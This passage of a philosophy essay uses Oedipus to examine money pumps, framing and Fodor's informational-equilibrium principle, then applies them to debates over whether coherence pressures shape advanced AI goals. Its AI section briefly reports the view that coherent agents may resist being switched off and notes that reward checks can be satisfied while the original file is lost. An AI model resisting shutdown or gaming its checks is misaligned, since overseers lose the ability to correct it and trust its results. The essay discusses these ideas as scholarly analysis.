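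The pump works only if the trader controls which frame Oedipus is in at each offer, Oedipus does not look ahead, and the prices are small compared with the strength of his preferences. The first trade must also be reversible. A trader could sell Agamemnon the order for the sacrifice and then its cancellation, but could not pump him once the sacrifice had taken place.

This version fails if Oedipus expects to pay for his release, because he then declines the first trade, seeing that it would leave him single and 2 poorer. But the trader can adapt, as he did with the investor who knew that she would get carried away. One evening, while Oedipus is thinking of Jocasta as his mother, the trader announces that he will come back in the morning, talk about her charms and offer the contract, now binding, for free. Oedipus knows that he would accept. He currently sees this as marrying his mother, which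 he ranks below staying single, so he pays 1 to keep the trader away. He ends up single and 1 poorer, when he could have stayed single for free by refusing the contract in the morning.

This second loss is less embarrassing than the first. We would probably think it sensible for someone trying to stop drinking to pay a hotel to empty the minibar. Oedipus, too, is paying to protect himself from a mood he expects and does not trust. As with the other strategies that work over time, we cannot tell from the loss which of his two attitudes is at fault.

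### Keeping both frames in view

Both pumps need Oedipus to see the marriage in one way at a time, but Bermúdez's ideal reasoner sees it both ways at once. In Bermúdez's account of how people might resolve political disputes, for example, someone has to take up the "gun control" and "gun safety" frames together, knowing that both describe restrictions on owning guns. If Oedipus keeps both "Jocasta" and "my mother" in mind throughout, he learns nothing new from the reminder, and it does not change what he will pay. The pumps are therefore weak evidence against Bermúdez's view.

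If Oedipus regularly turns down the trader's first offer, the trader gets nothing, but Oedipus behaves just like a man who prefers staying single. If he regularly accepts and keeps the contract, he behaves like a man who prefers the marriage. In either case, one ordinary preference would explain what he does. The protection may also be unreliable, because Bermúdez concedes that people may not really hold two frames at once but switch quickly between them. A trader who times his offers well could then still exploit them.

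Oedipus could instead adopt a rule of trading only when the trade looks better under both frames. When he is single, he refuses the contract because she is his mother. If he already had the contract, he would refuse to give it up because she is Jocasta. He keeps whatever he has, so he loses money to neither pump. But the rule can also make him miss free money. If the trader first offers him the contract for free, and then offers to release him from it and give him 1, accepting both offers would leave him single and 1 richer, which is better than being single under either frame. Under the rule he would refuse the first offer, and if he accepted it anyway, he would have to refuse the second. He could collect the money by treating the two trades as a package, if he can trust himself to go through with the second.

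This rule is natural for someone with no overall preference between the marriage and staying single, which may be the best description of him. He has reasons on each side and has not found a way to weigh them. He need not be indifferent, because if he were, a present of 1 for staying single would make him prefer it, and it doesn't. If this description is right, he doesn't violate extensionality, since he has the same unsettled attitude to the marriage whatever it is called. He violates completeness instead. Many philosophers think rationality does not require completeness, although Gustafsson argues that money pumps count against such gaps too. Bermúdez's main claim would fail, because the conflict would be between reasons, not preferences.

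Richard Pettigrew, whose view Dohrn follows, thinks the answer depends on what we use preferences for. If they record judgments about which option is better, we should treat an agent like Macbeth as indifferent, because he judges neither option better absolutely. If they are meant to explain behaviour, we should attribute to him one ordinary set of preferences at first and a different one later. On this second reading, the trader exploits a change in Oedipus's tastes between offers, like that of the investor who grew fond of a painting. Such a change is not irrational in itself. But Oedipus knows that a reminder of something he already knows will change his tastes, so he has good reason to make up his mind before the trader arrives.

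## Whether coherence pushes goals toward the things themselves

Suppose the informed Oedipus now ranks the marriage the same however he describes the bride. His preferences are now coherent, but we can still ask why he settled on that ranking, and whether his preference is about Jocasta herself or about something he believes about her, such as that she is his mother.

### What a believed identity requires

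Suppose an agent thinks of something as a and of something as b, and has credence p that a is b. If they are different things, a is worth x to the agent and b is worth y. If they are one thing, it is worth v. The two values are then

a: (1−p)·x + p·v

b: (1−p)·y + p·v

and the gap between them is (1−p)·(x−y). As the agent becomes more confident of the identity, the gap has to narrow, and if the agent is certain, it has to close. The investor with a credence of 0.2 that Hesperus is Phosphorus priced the shares at 88 and 16, which is a gap of 0.8·(100−10) = 72. With a credence of 0.99, she would have to price them within 0.9 of each other.

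The calculation assumes that the thing has the same value v however the agent thinks of it. An agent with quasi-cyclical preferences violates this assumption, but anyone who accepts extensionality accepts it.

Whether a really is b makes no difference to the calculation. An agent that is certain they are different may value them as differently as it likes, even if they are the same thing, while an agent that is certain they are the same has to value them alike, even if it is wrong.

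Oedipus made a mistake of this second kind long before his wedding. In Sophocles's play, he grows up in Corinth, certain that its queen, Merope, is his mother. When the oracle at Delphi tells him that he will marry his mother, he leaves Corinth for good to avoid Merope, and his travels take him to Thebes and Jocasta. His attitudes were coherent, since he was equally horrified by marrying Merope and by marrying his mother. But his belief was false, so his coherence led him to avoid the wrong woman.

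Coherence could therefore align an agent's values with the things themselves only if the agent had true beliefs about which descriptions refer to the same thing. Agents often have a reason to find this out, because knowing it can improve their choices and better-informed traders can profit from their ignorance. But an agent who would act the same way whatever the answer can coherently choose not to investigate.

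### Which value survives

Before Oedipus knows that Jocasta is his mother, he values an innocent marriage to her at 100 and a marriage to his mother at −1000. Once he is certain, both marriages must have the same value to him, v, but he can satisfy the axioms with v at −1000, 100 or any other number. In the play, his horror of incest completely outweighs the appeal of marrying Jocasta.

A discovery can also have the opposite effect. In the legend of Theseus, King Aegeus of Athens is about to poison a young stranger he fears when he recognises the stranger's sword as one he had left for his son to find. He knocks the cup away and welcomes him. Aegeus had been hostile to the stranger and had longed for his son, and after the discovery he keeps the longing and loses the hostility.

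Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta assuming she was unrelated to him, and Aegeus wanted to kill the stranger assuming he was an enemy. Each discovery removes the assumption behind one attitude and leaves the other unchanged, so neither man averages his old values.

Attitudes toward someone under a description don't always survive, though they did in both stories, where the descriptions were "my mother" and "my son". Suppose a woman learns that her husband of thirty years was the boy who bullied her at school, whom she has hated ever since. She may well go on loving him and stop hating the boy. The axioms don't decide which attitude survives in these cases, since she would also satisfy them if she left him.

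An agent can also value two presentations alike without caring about the thing they present. If a messenger told the horrified Oedipus that Jocasta was not his mother after all, his horror would presumably vanish. He had objected to incest all along, and for a while he believed that marrying Jocasta was incest.

### Merope

The play contains a discovery much like this one. A messenger from Corinth reports that the king, Polybus, has died. Oedipus says he still dreads marrying Merope, and the messenger tells him she is not his mother, so he no longer has any reason for that dread. But he presumably also loved Merope as his mother, and it is less clear what should happen to his love.

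Suppose two men, Damon and Lycus, are in his position. Each has a credence of 0.9 that Merope is his birth mother and 0.1 that Jocasta is. Neither has met Jocasta, so marriage does not affect what they want. Damon wants his birth mother to be safe, whoever she is, while Lycus wants Merope to be safe, whether or not she is his birth mother. The table shows the most each man would pay, in gold pieces, for a guard to protect each woman.

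| | Merope is his mother (0.9) | Jocasta is his mother (0.1) | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damon, to protect Merope | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Damon, to protect Jocasta | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Lycus, to protect Merope | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lycus, to protect Jocasta | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both men learn that Jocasta is the mother, Damon shifts all his concern to Jocasta, while Lycus keeps all of his for Merope. Despite these opposite responses, both men satisfy all four axioms if each ranks his options and the lotteries over them by expected utility. Each can also say today what he will pay tomorrow in either case.

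A trader cannot exploit these announcements. Damon is safe for the same reason the investor was, because each of his prices today is the expected value of tomorrow's price. Lycus is safe because his prices never change. Someone in between, who would pay 60 to protect Merope even if she were not his mother, is also safe if his price today is 0.9·100 + 0.1·60 = 96.

We could criticise Damon if he forecast his reaction wrongly. Suppose he says today that he would pay nothing to protect Merope if she turned out not to be his mother, but when he hears the news he would still pay 100. A trader who foresaw this could use a conditional sale and a side bet, as with the investor who got carried away, to take 0.1·100 = 10 from him whichever woman is his mother. Damon's forecast and his later feelings disagree, but he could fix this by changing either one. And if it had never occurred to him that Merope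 might not be his mother, he would have made no forecast.

Damon cares about whoever fits a description, and Lycus may too, though he seems to care about Merope herself. Lycus may love Merope because she brought him up. If he then learned that a nurse had done all the work while Merope was away, his affection might move to the nurse. His concern is about Merope herself only if it would survive every discovery of this sort. Some people may love like that, but coherence does not require it. One man can also have attitudes of both kinds, so Oedipus could stop dreading marriage to Merope and go on loving her.

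### Fodor's principle

A better argument that goals are pulled toward the things themselves starts from the fact that people mostly get what they want. Jerry Fodor made it in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), where he argued that the laws of psychology might refer only to the things people think about, and not to how people think of them.

One such law says that if someone wants something and believes they can bring it about, they will try to, other things being equal. Aydede and Robbins (2001) explain in *Are Frege Cases Exceptions to Intentional Generalizations?* that Oedipus seems to refute this law if we read it as being about referents. He wanted not to marry his mother, who was in fact Jocasta, and believed he could avoid it, but he married her. Fodor answers that Oedipus is merely an exception of the kind that "other things being equal" allows.

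Anyone could save a false law by calling its counterexamples exceptions, so Fodor needs a reason for doing so here. He offers a principle of informational equilibrium, according to which agents normally act as they would if they had "all the information that God has". He supports it with three premises:

- You cannot choose A over B unless you believe that you would prefer A to B if you knew all the facts.
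- The success of an action is accidental unless the beliefs behind it are true.
- No psychology of belief and desire can treat the normal success of rational actions as an accident.

It is plausible that coherence pushes goals toward the things themselves. Suppose Smith wants one thing and wants to avoid another, without knowing that they are the same thing. Fodor says that when Smith gets it, it will taste of ashes. If most people were usually in Smith's position, acting sensibly would satisfy their desires only by luck. Since acting sensibly usually works, people must mostly know when two descriptions fit the same thing, at least where it matters to what they do. We can then usually predict their behaviour from the things they want, without asking how they think of those things.

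Aydede and Robbins reply that the principle can mean several things and that none of them gives Fodor what he needs. It might mean that people act on full enough information most of the time. This is probably true, but it does not exclude Oedipus, who knew nearly all the identities he acted on. The two famous exceptions were when he killed his father and when he married his mother. Or it might mean that nobody counts as a normal agent without such information, but then psychology would not apply to Oedipus, and audiences would hardly find his story so compelling. Or it might mean that an agent is abnormal only on the occasions when it lacks the information. That would exclude only those two acts, but they point out that it assumes what Fodor is trying to show unless he has an independent argument for it.

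The three premises are supposed to provide that argument, but at most they imply that rational actions usually succeed and that this is no accident. They do not imply that any particular rational action succeeds. To show that Oedipus was an abnormal agent on his wedding day, Fodor would have to assume that every rational action succeeds, and then psychology could not explain any failure.

The first premise also seems to be false. Aydede and Robbins imagine someone who needs sugar quickly and has to choose between orange and green sweets without reading the labels. The orange ones contain cholesterol, which this person would rather avoid. The green ones probably don't, but there is a 0.1 chance that they contain mint, to which the person is dangerously allergic. It is sensible to take an orange sweet, even while believing that anyone who knew all the facts would probably take a green one.

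Uncertainty about an identity can have the same effect. Suppose Oedipus had a credence of 0.2 that Jocasta was his mother. With the utilities from the first table for the wedding, marrying her would be worth 0.8·100 + 0.2·(−1000) = −120. It would be rational for him to stay single, even though he would think it 80 percent likely that he would marry her if he knew the truth.

Fodor suggests in a footnote that the strengths of the preference and the conviction have to match. That does not help in these cases, because the preference is strong and the conviction is weak.

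We could also define a rational action as one based only on true beliefs, which would make Oedipus irrational by definition. Aydede and Robbins do not object to using the word this way, but they distinguish this sense from the ordinary notion, on which people have to justify their beliefs as well as they can, and whether those beliefs are true depends on the world. The ordinary notion can explain why sensible actions tend to succeed. Careful people tend to have well-justified beliefs, well-justified beliefs tend to be true, and acting on true beliefs tends to work. On this account, we should expect people to fail sometimes because two presentations turn out to be of the same thing.

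### Explaining behaviour and requiring rationality

Fodor's principle is a claim about which facts a psychologist may leave out when explaining what people do. Even if it were true, nothing would follow about what Oedipus ought to want. Similarly, an albino raven is an exception to the law that ravens are black, but that doesn't mean it ought to change its colour.

Fodor's critics mostly questioned whether his psychology could explain enough. Almotahari and Gray's *Frege Cases and Rationalizing Explanations* quotes the philosopher D. Arjo as saying that "Oedipus's behaviour seems perfectly rational and understandable", unlike that of someone who has taken LSD or been hit on the head with a plank. Jerome Wakefield argued that psychology must also explain why people do not do things, such as why Lois Lane does not ask Clark Kent for help when a villain attacks.

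Heck (2012), in *Solving Frege's Puzzle*, adds that discovering an identity is one of the most ordinary things a mind does. Heck once saw a cat outside that looked like Joe, an indoor cat, and realised after a minute or two that it was Joe, who had escaped. If psychology ignores cases in which someone has two unconnected presentations of one thing, it cannot explain how Heck came to recognise Joe. Fodor has since told Heck that he no longer holds the view.

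Almotahari and Gray (2020) give the most careful current defence of individuating content by reference, in *Frege Cases and Bad Psychological Laws*. Their character Fred wants to be in favour with his neighbour, Samuel Clemens. When Fred hears that Clemens is vain, he writes him a flattering letter. In another version, Fred hears that Mark Twain is vain but does not write, because he does not realise that Twain is Clemens.

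Either of two laws might explain Fred's letter. Under the first, anyone who wants a person's favour and believes that person to be vain will flatter them, other things being equal. The second also requires that the desire and the belief present the person in the same way. The second law seems better because it also fits the version in which Fred writes no letter, but Almotahari and Gray argue that it is too detailed.

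Their test comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Suppose a pigeon has learned to peck at a button whenever it lights red, and one day it pecks at a scarlet light. The pigeon pecked because the light was red, not because it was scarlet, since it would have pecked at any other red. Similarly, we should ask whether Fred would still have written if he had wanted the same man's favour, and thought the same man vain, without using the presentation "Clemens" for both.

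Almotahari and Gray say that the letter would still have gone out if Fred had thought of his neighbour as "Twain", because he would probably have thought of him that way in both his desire and his belief. A person's desire and belief normally share a presentation because the person forms both by keeping track of one individual. They compare this to two pennies that leave the same mint a second apart. If one penny had had a different design, the other would almost certainly have had it too. So sharing a presentation is a background condition, and the law need not include it.

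In their later paper, Almotahari and Gray describe how this tracking works. Frederica wants her neighbour Stefani to be happy. She uses what she knows about Stefani's address and manner to visit her and find out that she is sad, which gives Frederica a reason to cheer her up. In another version, Frederica hears on the radio that Lady Gaga is unhappy, but doesn't know that Lady Gaga is Stefani. Her belief and her desire would fit together if she connected them, but only because they happen to be about the same woman. Almotahari and Gray also observe that no action is reasonable just because two of someone's thoughts are, unknown to them, about the same thing.

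Attitudes do tend to gather around things. People who investigate someone form beliefs about that individual and connect those beliefs with what they already want for him or her. But this happens within a single way of keeping track of someone. It does not determine what Frederica should feel when she learns that her neighbour is the singer she has always disliked.

Almotahari and Gray also don't use their theory to accuse anyone of incoherence. They agree with Arjo about Oedipus, and point out that a law about referents covers much of what he did. Under this law, someone who wants to marry a person, and believes that the person wants to marry them, will normally propose. They also allow explanations that mention how a person's thoughts are connected, including explanations of why someone did nothing. They regard these explanations as less basic, in the way that "albino ravens are white"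 depends on facts about ravens in general.

But to judge coherence, we need the information that their basic laws leave out. Almotahari and Gray call two thoughts "coordinated" when the thinker directly represents them as being about the same thing. Before Oedipus discovers who Jocasta is, his desire to marry her and his desire not to marry his mother are not coordinated, so having both does not make him incoherent. If we individuate content by reference, we still have to record whether thoughts are coordinated, but we record it somewhere other than in their content. Similarly, Rupert (2008), in *Frege's puzzle and Frege cases*, takes the content of a belief to be fixed by the things it is about, and explains behaviour partly by the different mental symbols that can stand for one thing.

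The defence is also limited, because Almotahari and Gray leave open whether thoughts about oneself need a special kind of content. In an example based on one by John Perry, a hiker sees a man in a mirror who is about to be attacked by a bear, and shouts a warning. If he had realised that he was the man, he would have rolled into a ball. This matters for Oedipus because "my mother" also contains a thought about oneself, of the kind that Chalmers's centered worlds were meant to capture.

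### Coherence as a pressure on artificial agents

Writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether pressure to be coherent will shape the goals of advanced systems. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why an artificial agent should care that expected utility theory is popular with academics. The usual answer is that an agent departing from the theory will sometimes give up things it values and get nothing in return, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will not let this happen. Many people infer that such an agent will pursue its goals relentlessly and may resist attempts to switch it off.

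Adam Bales rejects three claims that would let us predict the behaviour of such systems in this way. According to a summary by Harris, these claims are that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected utility maximiser will do. The third claim depends on individuation. If we know only that Damon and Lycus maximise expected utility, we cannot tell which of them will send a guard to Jocasta.

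In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley goes further and denies that any theorem supports the usual answer. Thornley points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losing money. Money pump arguments are, but they rest on assumptions an agent could reject. In particular, an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

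Suppose such an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, even if the egg comes with a one-dollar loss. If it turns down the egg, it might later face a choice between the album and the same egg minus a dollar. Under Thornley's rule, it takes the album, so it never ends up with less than it could have had. But the rule works only if the agent recognises the egg. If the seller calls it "lot 12" and the agent does not realise this is the egg it turned down, the rule gives it no reason to refuse.

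Thornley does not discuss cases like this, but he says that if an agent does not know in advance what trades are coming, we can blame its losses on its lack of knowledge and not on its preferences. The same seems right for an agent that does not know what it is trading. Its losses give it a reason to find out more about lot 12, but no reason to change how much it likes eggs.

The researcher Rohin Shah made a different objection, which resembles Broome's emptiness problem. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can always describe an agent as wanting exactly the history that its behaviour produces. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a creature that lies on the ground twitching, which may want exactly those twitches in that order. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not necessarily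 fallen for a money pump, because they may have wanted to visit Paris and come back.

Grace accepts all this but thinks it misses the point, because the internal states that produce an agent's behaviour can conflict even if an observer could make sense of the behaviour. In one example, an assistant program buys a gym membership for $5 a week, switches to a $7 version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had for $5. If it really wants a good membership and a low price, it has a reason to change how it chooses. Grace adds that its makers have a similar reason, and that a coherent rival might do better.

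This reply treats individuation as a fact about the agent, much as Blume and colleagues do, and Grace spells out the consequence. A creature that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue balls, in no particular pattern, is likely to settle on a single value, such as twelve. But a creature that values it at fifteen on Tuesdays and ten on other days faces no obvious internal pressure to change, because its preferences are coherent. The same is true of an investor who values Hesperus shares at 100 and Phosphorus shares at 10 and takes them for different things. She would have to value them equally if she learned that they were the same, whereas the creature already knows when it is Tuesday and has no such discovery to make.

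Grace also guesses that agents that become more coherent will end up much as they were, only less conflicted. This is plausible for the balls, where the creature's prices vary for no reason. It is less plausible when an agent discovers that two descriptions refer to the same thing. Oedipus learns something that cancels one of his reasons, rather than settling on a value somewhere between love and horror.

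More pressure may come from outside the agent. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and whose assistant then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together they could have done better, so the owner has a reason to alter the assistant, even though it is coherent by its own standards. But this pushes the assistant toward whatever the owner cares about, which need not be a thing in itself. An owner who wants the exact ring her grandmother wore needs an assistant that tracks that ring under any description, but if she wants any ring of the same design, an assistant that cared about the particular ring would waste her money.

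Nobody knows how strong these pressures are. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) says only that there appears to be "non-zero pressure" toward coherence. Grace notes that people are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years under this pressure.

The terms of this debate have not changed much. Much of it takes place on the forum LessWrong, which keeps a list of posts called *Coherence Arguments*. In May 2026 the posts at the top of that list, including those by Yudkowsky, Shah and Thornley, were all at least two years old. The standard examples in the debate distinguish outcomes by time or by history. A further question arises when an agent has two names for one thing. Grace comes close to this question when discussing red balls but does not ask it there.

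The question matters in practice for agents that work on computers, where two names often refer to the same file. Suppose a user asks an agent to rewrite the file "draft" and leave the file "archive" alone, but both names open the same document. An agent that does not know this will overwrite the text it was trying to protect, even though its preferences are coherent, as Oedipus's were before he married his mother.

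Developers now train many agents by rewarding results that a program can check, and what an agent learns to care about may depend on what the program checks. If the program looks only for a file called "archive", the agent earns its reward even when the original text has been lost. If the program compares the archived text with the original, training favours agents that check what both names point to before writing.
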